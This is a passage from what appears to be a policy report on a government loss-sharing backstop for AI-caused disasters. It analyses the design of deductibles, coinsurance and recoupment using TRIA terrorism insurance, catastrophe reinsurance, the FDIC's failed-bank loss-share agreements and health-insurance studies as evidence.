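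A developer's share should also have a more direct effect than an insurer's, because the developer can test, monitor and shut down its own models, whereas a terrorism insurer can only try to influence the people who protect buildings. In the running example, precaution B halves a $100 billion loss and saves a developer with a 10% share $50 million a year. Suppose the government instead reinsured the developer's insurer on TRIA's terms, with a $5 billion deductible and a 20% share of losses above it. B would then save the insurer $100 million a year. If the insurer could verify only half of B's effect and lowered the premium accordingly, the developer would save the same $50 million. The insurer would also need $24 billion to pay its part of a $100 billion loss, which is more than the whole insurance market currently offers a single company.

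Terrorism also differs from AI accidents because attackers choose their targets. *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor* (Hemenway, 2026) quotes Jimi Grande of an insurers' trade association as saying that "terrorists can and will adapt to counter any efforts to protect ourselves". If a barrier at one tower sends attackers to another, it partly shifts the loss instead of preventing it. A weak incentive for private security may then do less harm than the size of the federal share suggests. But an AI developer that fixes a defect doesn't move the accident to a competitor. The difference is smaller for deliberate misuse, because a criminal turned away by one developer may try another's model.

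TRIA's deductible grows with the insurer's business, and a similar rule could suit AI developers, whose finances change quickly. A deductible of 20% of the previous year's revenue would be $5 billion for a developer with $25 billion of revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer that gives away its model's weights might earn almost nothing from them and owe almost no deductible, although it would have the least control over the damage. Captives can exploit a similar weakness in TRIA, since a captive that charges its owner a low premium also gets a low deductible.

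The deductible would also encourage AI developers to concentrate their risk, as it does insurers. A developer that relies on one model for all its customers, with a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, expects to pay $145 million a year. If it divided its customers between two independent models, each with a 1% chance of a $50 billion loss, it would expect to pay $190 million, because it could have to pay the deductible twice. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year either way, but most governments would prefer the smaller disasters.

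An AI backstop should not copy TRIA's $100 billion limit unchanged. That limit protects the Treasury by leaving losses above it with policyholders. If insured losses reached $125 billion, policyholders would receive roughly 80% of what their policies promised, so a business with a $10 million claim would get about $8 million. A cap on an AI developer's share would instead expose the Treasury, because the government would pay whatever the developer no longer owed.

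If an AI backstop copied TRIA's $100 billion limit, the law would have to say whether the developer remained liable for losses above it. If the law released the developer, as TRIA releases insurers, victims would bear the excess and the developer would gain nothing by stopping the damage. If the law kept the developer liable, the developer would owe all of the excess. A developer with $50 billion of assets would have paid $14.5 billion by the time the loss reached the limit, and would run out of money when the loss reached $135.5 billion. It would have a very strong incentive to contain the loss up to that point and none after it. Either way, many victims would go unpaid, and most of them, unlike TRIA's policyholders, would not have chosen to rely on the policy.

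Recoupment could work differently in an industry with only a few companies. TRIA spreads its surcharge over so many businesses that none has a noticeable effect on its own bill. Suppose instead that the government recovered 140% of its payments from AI developers in proportion to their revenue, and that the developer responsible for the disaster earned a quarter of the industry's revenue. In the running example, the government would pay $85.5 billion and collect $119.7 billion, $29.9 billion of it from that developer. Each further dollar of damage would cost the developer 10 cents through its share and 31.5 cents through recoupment, so a surcharge meant only to repay the Treasury would give it about three times as much incentive as the share does.

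That incentive depends on the developer surviving with its revenue intact, but customers may leave after a disaster. The other developers would pay the remaining three quarters however careful they had been, which would give them good reason to demand common safety standards. But they might struggle to raise the money just when investors had lost confidence in the whole industry. Collecting the surcharge from customers instead, as TRIA does, would avoid that funding problem but remove most of the incentive.

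### Extending the programme to cyber and AI losses

Congress could try to cover AI disasters by adding them to TRIA, which already has rules and officials. The history of cyber insurance suggests that this would leave large gaps. TRIA's text doesn't mention cyberattacks, and when state regulators created a separate category for cyber liability insurance in 2016, it was unclear whether the programme covered it. The Treasury announced later that year that it did, and added this to its regulations in 2021. Despite the announcement, the share of cyber policyholders who bought the terrorism cover fell from 66% in 2018 to 56% in 2020.

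The doubt arose because TRIA excludes professional liability insurance, which pays when a firm's faulty work or advice harms a customer. Policies that cover a software company's mistakes are often of this kind. The programme might therefore exclude an AI developer's own insurance even when it covers the property insurance of the developer's customers.

TRIA also covers only deliberate attacks. If a defective AI model caused a hospital network to fail, the losses could be enormous, but TRIA would not cover them. If a terrorist used an AI model to attack a power grid and the Treasury certified the attack, the government would share the losses of the insurers that covered the damaged businesses. The model's developer would owe nothing under the statute, although the victims or their insurers might still sue the developer.

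Another gap in TRIA is its limited coverage of losses from an engineered pathogen. The programme doesn't exclude biological attacks, but it reimburses only losses that insurers have agreed to cover, and most commercial policies contain exclusions that would probably apply to such attacks. Workers' compensation is the main exception. The Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that insurers were still generally unwilling to cover nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks. TRIA also leaves out health and life insurance, where much of the cost of a pandemic would fall.

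An AI backstop built on private insurance would have the same weakness, since insurers are already excluding AI risks from ordinary policies. TRIA deals with exclusions by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, but customers may decline it. A judgment-proof AI developer would probably decline AI cover offered this way, so the government would have to make the insurance compulsory or contract with developers directly.

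The Foundation for Defense of Democracies has proposed a cyber reinsurance programme that keeps TRIA's main parts, including coinsurance. Its designers, like those of an AI programme, would have to decide whose behaviour the coinsurance should influence. If only the victims' insurers pay it, they may press their customers to install updates and keep backups, but the company that sold the faulty software owes nothing under the scheme. For AI disasters, the government could charge the victims' insurers a small share to encourage careful claims handling and charge the developer a separate share to encourage containment. If the insurers paid 5% and the developer 10%, the government would still pay 85% of each dollar above the deductible.

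## Evidence from other loss-sharing contracts

TRIA has never paid a claim, so evidence that a percentage share changes behaviour has to come from contracts that pay out more often. Insurers share catastrophe losses with reinsurers, the US government shared losses with the buyers of failed banks after 2008, and patients pay a percentage of their medical bills. None of these contracts involves a company whose product might cause a rare disaster, so the evidence is indirect.

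### Catastrophe reinsurance

In a typical catastrophe contract, an insurer bears losses up to a retention, and a reinsurer pays most of the next layer up to a limit. Froot (1999), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, reports that the insurer usually also keeps 5% to 20% of that layer, and that this helps reduce moral hazard.

His main example is USAA, which insures US military officers and their families. In 1997 it bought cover for losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from a single catastrophe. The contract covered 80% of the losses in that range, so USAA would bear the other 20%, up to $100 million.

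As under TRIA, the 20% share gives the insurer a reason to check claims. Removing $10 million of inflated claims would save USAA $2 million after a $1.2 billion hurricane, but the full $10 million after a $1.8 billion one, because USAA had no cover above $1.5 billion. A public backstop instead leaves the developer with the weakest incentive in the largest losses. Reinsurance practice is therefore better evidence for a percentage share of mid-sized losses than of extreme ones.

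An insurer might keep a share of losses simply because cover is expensive, so the existence of a share also doesn't prove that it makes insurers more careful. USAA paid $24 million for cover with expected claims of about $2.5 million a year. At the same rate, insuring the other 20% of the layer would have cost it $6 million for expected claims of about $630,000.

Economists disagree about why reinsurance prices are so high. Froot considers eight explanations and is most convinced by those based on reinsurers' difficulty in raising capital and their market power. Doherty and Smetters (2002), in *Moral Hazard in Reinsurance Markets*, suspect that moral hazard contributes. Reinsurance costs more relative to expected claims in the higher layers of loss, as one would expect if insurers took less care as they passed on more of their losses. Doherty and Smetters think moral hazard is especially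 severe after a natural disaster, when an insurer is overwhelmed with claims and can pass the cost of settling them to its reinsurer.

### How reinsurers respond to moral hazard

A reinsurer can inspect how the insurer chooses customers and settles claims, or it can raise the premium after heavy losses. A premium that rises with losses in the same period works like a percentage share of those losses that the insurer pays later. Doherty and Smetters expected reinsurers to rely on inspection when the insurer belongs to the same corporate group, because information is easier to get within a group, and on premiums when the two companies are unrelated.

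They tested this on 462 US property and liability insurers from 1988 to 1995. They had no data on individual contract terms, so they measured the price of reinsurance as premiums divided by reinsured losses. If reinsurers use prices to control moral hazard, heavy losses in one year should raise the price the next year, especially for insurers that pass on a large part of their losses. If reinsurers monitor insurers, the cost of monitoring should raise the price for those that pass on more of their losses, whatever their past losses were.

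The table gives the estimates. A negative number in the columns for past losses means that heavier losses raised the later price.

| Type of insurance | Past losses, same group | Past losses, unrelated firms | Monitoring, same group | Monitoring, unrelated firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | −2.34 | −1.73 | 13.76 | 2.00 (not significant) |
| Product and general liability | −2.95 | −0.66 | 13.98 | 0.48 (not significant) |
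| All lines | −0.90 | −2.26 | 2.44 (not significant) | 1.25 (not significant) |

Past losses affected prices in every comparison. Signs of monitoring appear only within corporate groups, and only for homeowners and liability insurance. In the working paper, Doherty and Smetters conclude that unrelated firms rely on prices, while firms in the same group rely mostly on monitoring and make little use of prices. The claim that firms in the same group make little use of prices fits the estimates poorly, because the price effect was larger within groups than between unrelated firms for both homeowners and liability insurance. That claim is missing from the abstract of the journal version (Doherty and Smetters 2005).

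A government and an AI developer are unrelated, and the government can't easily see what happens inside the company. If reinsurers' choices are a guide, the government should make the developer's payments depend on losses. But the study infers moral hazard from how reinsurers set prices, and doesn't measure whether those prices led insurers to inspect more buildings or check more claims.

*Testing for moral hazard in reinsurance markets* (Yan, 2013) comes closer to that question. It compares reinsurance inside corporate groups with reinsurance between unrelated firms in the three largest US reinsurance markets between 1995 and 2000. The paper tests for "residual" moral hazard, meaning whatever remains after reinsurers have done what they can to control it. Yan found none in private car liability or product liability, but it might exist in homeowners insurance, the most exposed of the three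 to natural catastrophes.

Yan also found that retention limits, which leave part of the loss with the insurer, were effective, while raising premiums after losses and maintaining long relationships were either unused or ineffective. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, but both could be right if reinsurers raise prices after a bad year without making insurers more careful. For an AI backstop, Yan's result supports making the developer pay part of the current loss rather than threatening it with higher fees later. It is less useful for choosing between a larger deductible and a percentage share, because an insurer's retention is often a fixed amount.

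Some insurers have avoided the problem with catastrophe bonds whose payouts don't depend on the insurer's own losses. Doherty and Smetters describe a bond for the insurer Tokyo Fire and Marine whose payout depended on the strength and location of an earthquake. The insurer keeps the whole benefit of settling its claims carefully, although the payout may not match its losses. This works because nobody can influence an earthquake, but a developer partly controls almost anything one could measure about an AI accident, such as how long a model stayed online or how many customers it affected.

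### The sale of failed banks after 2008

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, tries to find buyers for failed banks. It handled 489 failures between 2008 and 2013, and early in the crisis few buyers wanted the banks' loans. The FDIC therefore offered to pay part of the future losses on those loans. It sold 304 of the banks on these terms, according to *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the crisis. The agreements covered about $216 billion of loans and other assets.

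The buyers hadn't made the bad loans and could decide only how to handle them, for example by easing a borrower's terms, foreclosing or selling the loan. In this respect, they resembled a developer after its model has caused an accident, when it can affect only the size of the loss.

The FDIC's *Loss-Share Questions and Answers* sets out the terms. The FDIC typically paid 80% of losses up to a threshold, which was generally its own estimate of the total. In agreements signed up to March 26, 2010, it paid 95% of any losses above the threshold, so the buyer's share of further losses fell from 20% to 5% when losses turned out worse than expected.

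Suppose a buyer could avoid a $1 million loss by spending $100,000 of its own money to help a borrower recover. Below the threshold, the buyer would save $200,000, which is more than it spent. Above the threshold, it would save only $50,000, so it would do better to let the loan fail.

The terms then changed several times in 2010.

| Agreements offered | FDIC's share of losses | What the buyer saves by avoiding another $1 million loss |
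|---|---|---|
| 2008 to March 2010 | 80%, then 95% above the threshold | $200,000, then $50,000 |
| From April 2010 | 80% throughout | $200,000 |
| From June 2010 | Up to 80%, according to the buyer's bid | At least $200,000 |
| Tiered version, from September 2010 | High, then low, then high again | Most in the middle tier |

According to the FDIC's history, the agency ended the 95% rate because markets were improving, although the change looks like an attempt to correct a weak incentive in very large losses. Presumably buyers were less fearful and needed less protection. By then, 97 agreements included the 95% rate, about a third of all those the FDIC signed.

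The FDIC designed the tiered version of September 2010 to give buyers a better incentive to limit losses, but it still left them with only a small share of very large losses. In the first tier, the FDIC covered most of the losses, which were likely however well the buyer managed the loans. It covered much less in the middle tier. Above a second threshold, where losses would arise only if the buyer managed the loans badly or markets deteriorated, it again covered most of them. Buyers therefore had the strongest incentive where their work was most likely to matter, and a weaker one where bad luck might be to blame.

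A government could treat an AI developer in the same way. With the usual $5 billion deductible, it could charge 14.5% of losses between $20 billion and $70 billion and 5% of other losses above the deductible. The developer would still owe $14.5 billion for a $100 billion loss, as it would under a constant 10% share. Reducing a loss from $50 billion to $20 billion would save it $4.35 billion instead of $3 billion, but reducing a loss from $100 billion to $50 billion would save it $4.4 billion instead of $5 billion.

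The FDIC could base its thresholds on estimates for a known set of loans, but a government would have to guess the size of loss at which an AI developer's efforts matter most. Even the FDIC used its tiered version only 27 times because it was so complex.

### How the banks managed the loans

The FDIC relied on oversight as well as the buyers' 20% share of losses. In its questions and answers, it claimed that the agreements aligned the buyers' incentives with its own, but in its history it warned that the cover might make buyers less eager to limit losses. It therefore reviewed most buyers on site every year, and those with the largest portfolios twice a year. Buyers had to file quarterly reports and get approval for loan sales from the FDIC, which could stop payments to a buyer that broke the rules.

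The FDIC also required buyers to offer easier terms to homeowners who had fallen behind whenever this was likely to recover more money than foreclosure. By March 2017 the buyers had modified 25,736 mortgages. About two thirds of these were still active in the programme, and almost 80% of those were up to date. The FDIC considers this generally favourable, because the rating agency Fitch reported that at least 30% of modified loans elsewhere had defaulted again.

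The two figures measure different things, however. A loan that had already ended in foreclosure would no longer count as active, and some of the FDIC's modified loans were newer than those in Fitch's data. More importantly, the buyers modified these loans because their contracts required it, so the result can't show what they would have done with only their 20% share of losses as an incentive.

The FDIC estimates that the agreements saved it $42 billion compared with closing the banks and paying their insured depositors. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the share either. The FDIC estimated the savings at the time of each sale, before anyone knew how the buyer would manage the loans, and much of the saving may have come from the higher prices that buyers would pay for a protected portfolio. Banks sold with loss sharing cost the FDIC 18.2% of their assets, compared with 16.8% for most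 banks sold whole without it, but the banks sold with loss sharing had more bad loans to begin with.

One way to deal with such differences is to compare the buyers with banks that bid for the same failed banks and lost. *The Long-Run Effects of Losing Failed Bank Auctions* (Heitz, 2022) makes this comparison, but it examines returns to the buyers' shareholders. A buyer could do well for its shareholders while leaving large losses to the FDIC. The FDIC's history lists how its contracts affect buyers' behaviour as a question for future research.

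The agency also tried partnerships in which private managers had a direct stake in how much was collected on the loans. It put $26.2 billion of mostly troubled loans into 35 companies, sold part of each company to an investor, and let the investor manage the loans. Financial advisers had estimated that an immediate sale would raise 30% of the loans' book value. By June 2016 the expected recovery was 47.4%, and the managers had already collected most of it.

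The FDIC credits both well-aligned incentives and the managers' expertise, but rising property markets probably helped too. The 12 partnerships without FDIC financing recovered 33.4%, slightly less than their managers had first predicted, while the 23 with financing recovered 51.5%, well above the predicted 42.2%. Since every manager had a stake, the stake alone can't explain why only one group beat its forecast.

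### Two useful details in the bank agreements

The FDIC's agreements also show how a government can compensate a company for its expected share of losses without weakening its incentive to limit them. In the FDIC's example, a buyer takes over loans with a book value of $70 and bids for the bank at a discount of $7, which the FDIC pays at the sale. The loans bring in $50, so the loss is $20, of which the FDIC pays $16 and the buyer $4. The $7 discount more than covers the buyer's $4, but each extra dollar of loss would still have cost the buyer 20 cents, because the discount was fixed at the sale.

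A government that thought the 10% share too much for developers could likewise reduce each one's yearly fee by $95 million, the expected cost of the share in the running example. As long as the reduction didn't depend on the developer's care, precaution B, which halves a $100 billion loss, would still save the developer $50 million a year. The developer would still need $14.5 billion after a disaster, so the reduction would lower its average cost but not its risk of bankruptcy.

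The FDIC also shared in money recovered after a loss. On business loans, it shared losses for five years and recoveries for eight. Without the extra three years, a buyer could have written off a loan just before the cover ended, collected 80% of the loss and kept everything the borrower repaid afterwards. An AI developer might similarly pay victims and then recover money from a customer that had misused its model. If the government has paid 90% of that part of the loss, it should receive 90% of the recovery. The developer would then have less reason to pursue the customer, so the government might have to bring the claim itself.

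### Patients who reach a spending limit

Health insurance offers the best chance to observe people whose payments have reached a ceiling, because many patients reach one every year. In the most important experiment, which ran in the United States from 1974 to 1982, the research organisation RAND randomly assigned families to plans that charged them nothing, 25%, 50% or 95% of their medical bills, up to a yearly ceiling of at most $1,000 per family.

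Manning and colleagues (1987), in *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care*, found that people with free care spent about 45% more than those who paid 95% of the cost. The percentage mainly affected how often people sought treatment, and had much less effect on the cost of treatment once it had begun. This is a little discouraging for making developers pay a share of losses, which should be most useful after an accident has started. But doctors make most of the decisions during treatment, whereas a developer decides for itself whether to shut a model down.

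Until a family reaches its ceiling and further care becomes free, it might respond to the current price, such as 95 cents on the dollar, and to the price it expects to face by the end of the year. That expected price is close to zero if someone in the family is seriously ill. A family that thinks ahead will realise that postponing a $200 test in March may save it nothing by December.

RAND's researchers found little sign that families looked ahead in this way, but later work found that people do so to some extent. In *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Aron-Dine, Einav and colleagues (2015) studied workers who joined an employer's health plan at different times of year. Late joiners had the same deductible but fewer months to use it up, so they were less likely to reach the cheaper care beyond it. They used less care in their first months than early joiners did, although both groups faced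 the same current price.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues (2017), in *What Does a Deductible Do?*, found that workers responded strongly to the price they currently had to pay for care. When a large employer moved its workers from free care to a plan with a high deductible, their spending fell by about 12% to 14%. Even the sickest workers cut back while still under the deductible, though they could expect to pass it later that year.

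If developers behaved like those workers, a plain deductible would protect the public somewhat better than the earlier arithmetic suggests. In the faulty model example, a developer that looks ahead when the damage stands at $3 billion knows that stopping the damage will save it only the remaining $2 billion of the deductible. A developer that responds only to the current price treats every further dollar of damage as its own cost, and may act sooner. Once the damage passes $5 billion, the current and final prices are the same, so this advantage disappears.

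Patients are not a reliable guide to how companies will behave. They make many small decisions and see the bills within weeks, so they can learn what their plan costs them, whereas a developer may never experience the disaster it is insured against. Some patients also misunderstand their plans, or can't afford a bill in March even if it won't change the total they have paid by December. A large developer has lawyers and lenders who will read the terms of a backstop closely, so it is more likely to look ahead and notice that losses above a plain deductible cost it nothing.

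The decisions also differ, because a patient responds to a higher price by spending less, while a developer has to respond to a share of losses by spending more on monitoring and response plans that may never be needed. A government therefore can't use RAND's 45% to estimate how much more careful a 10% share would make a developer. That depends on how much a company's board would pay today to reduce a bill that has a 1% chance of arriving this year, and no experiment on patients measured anything like it.
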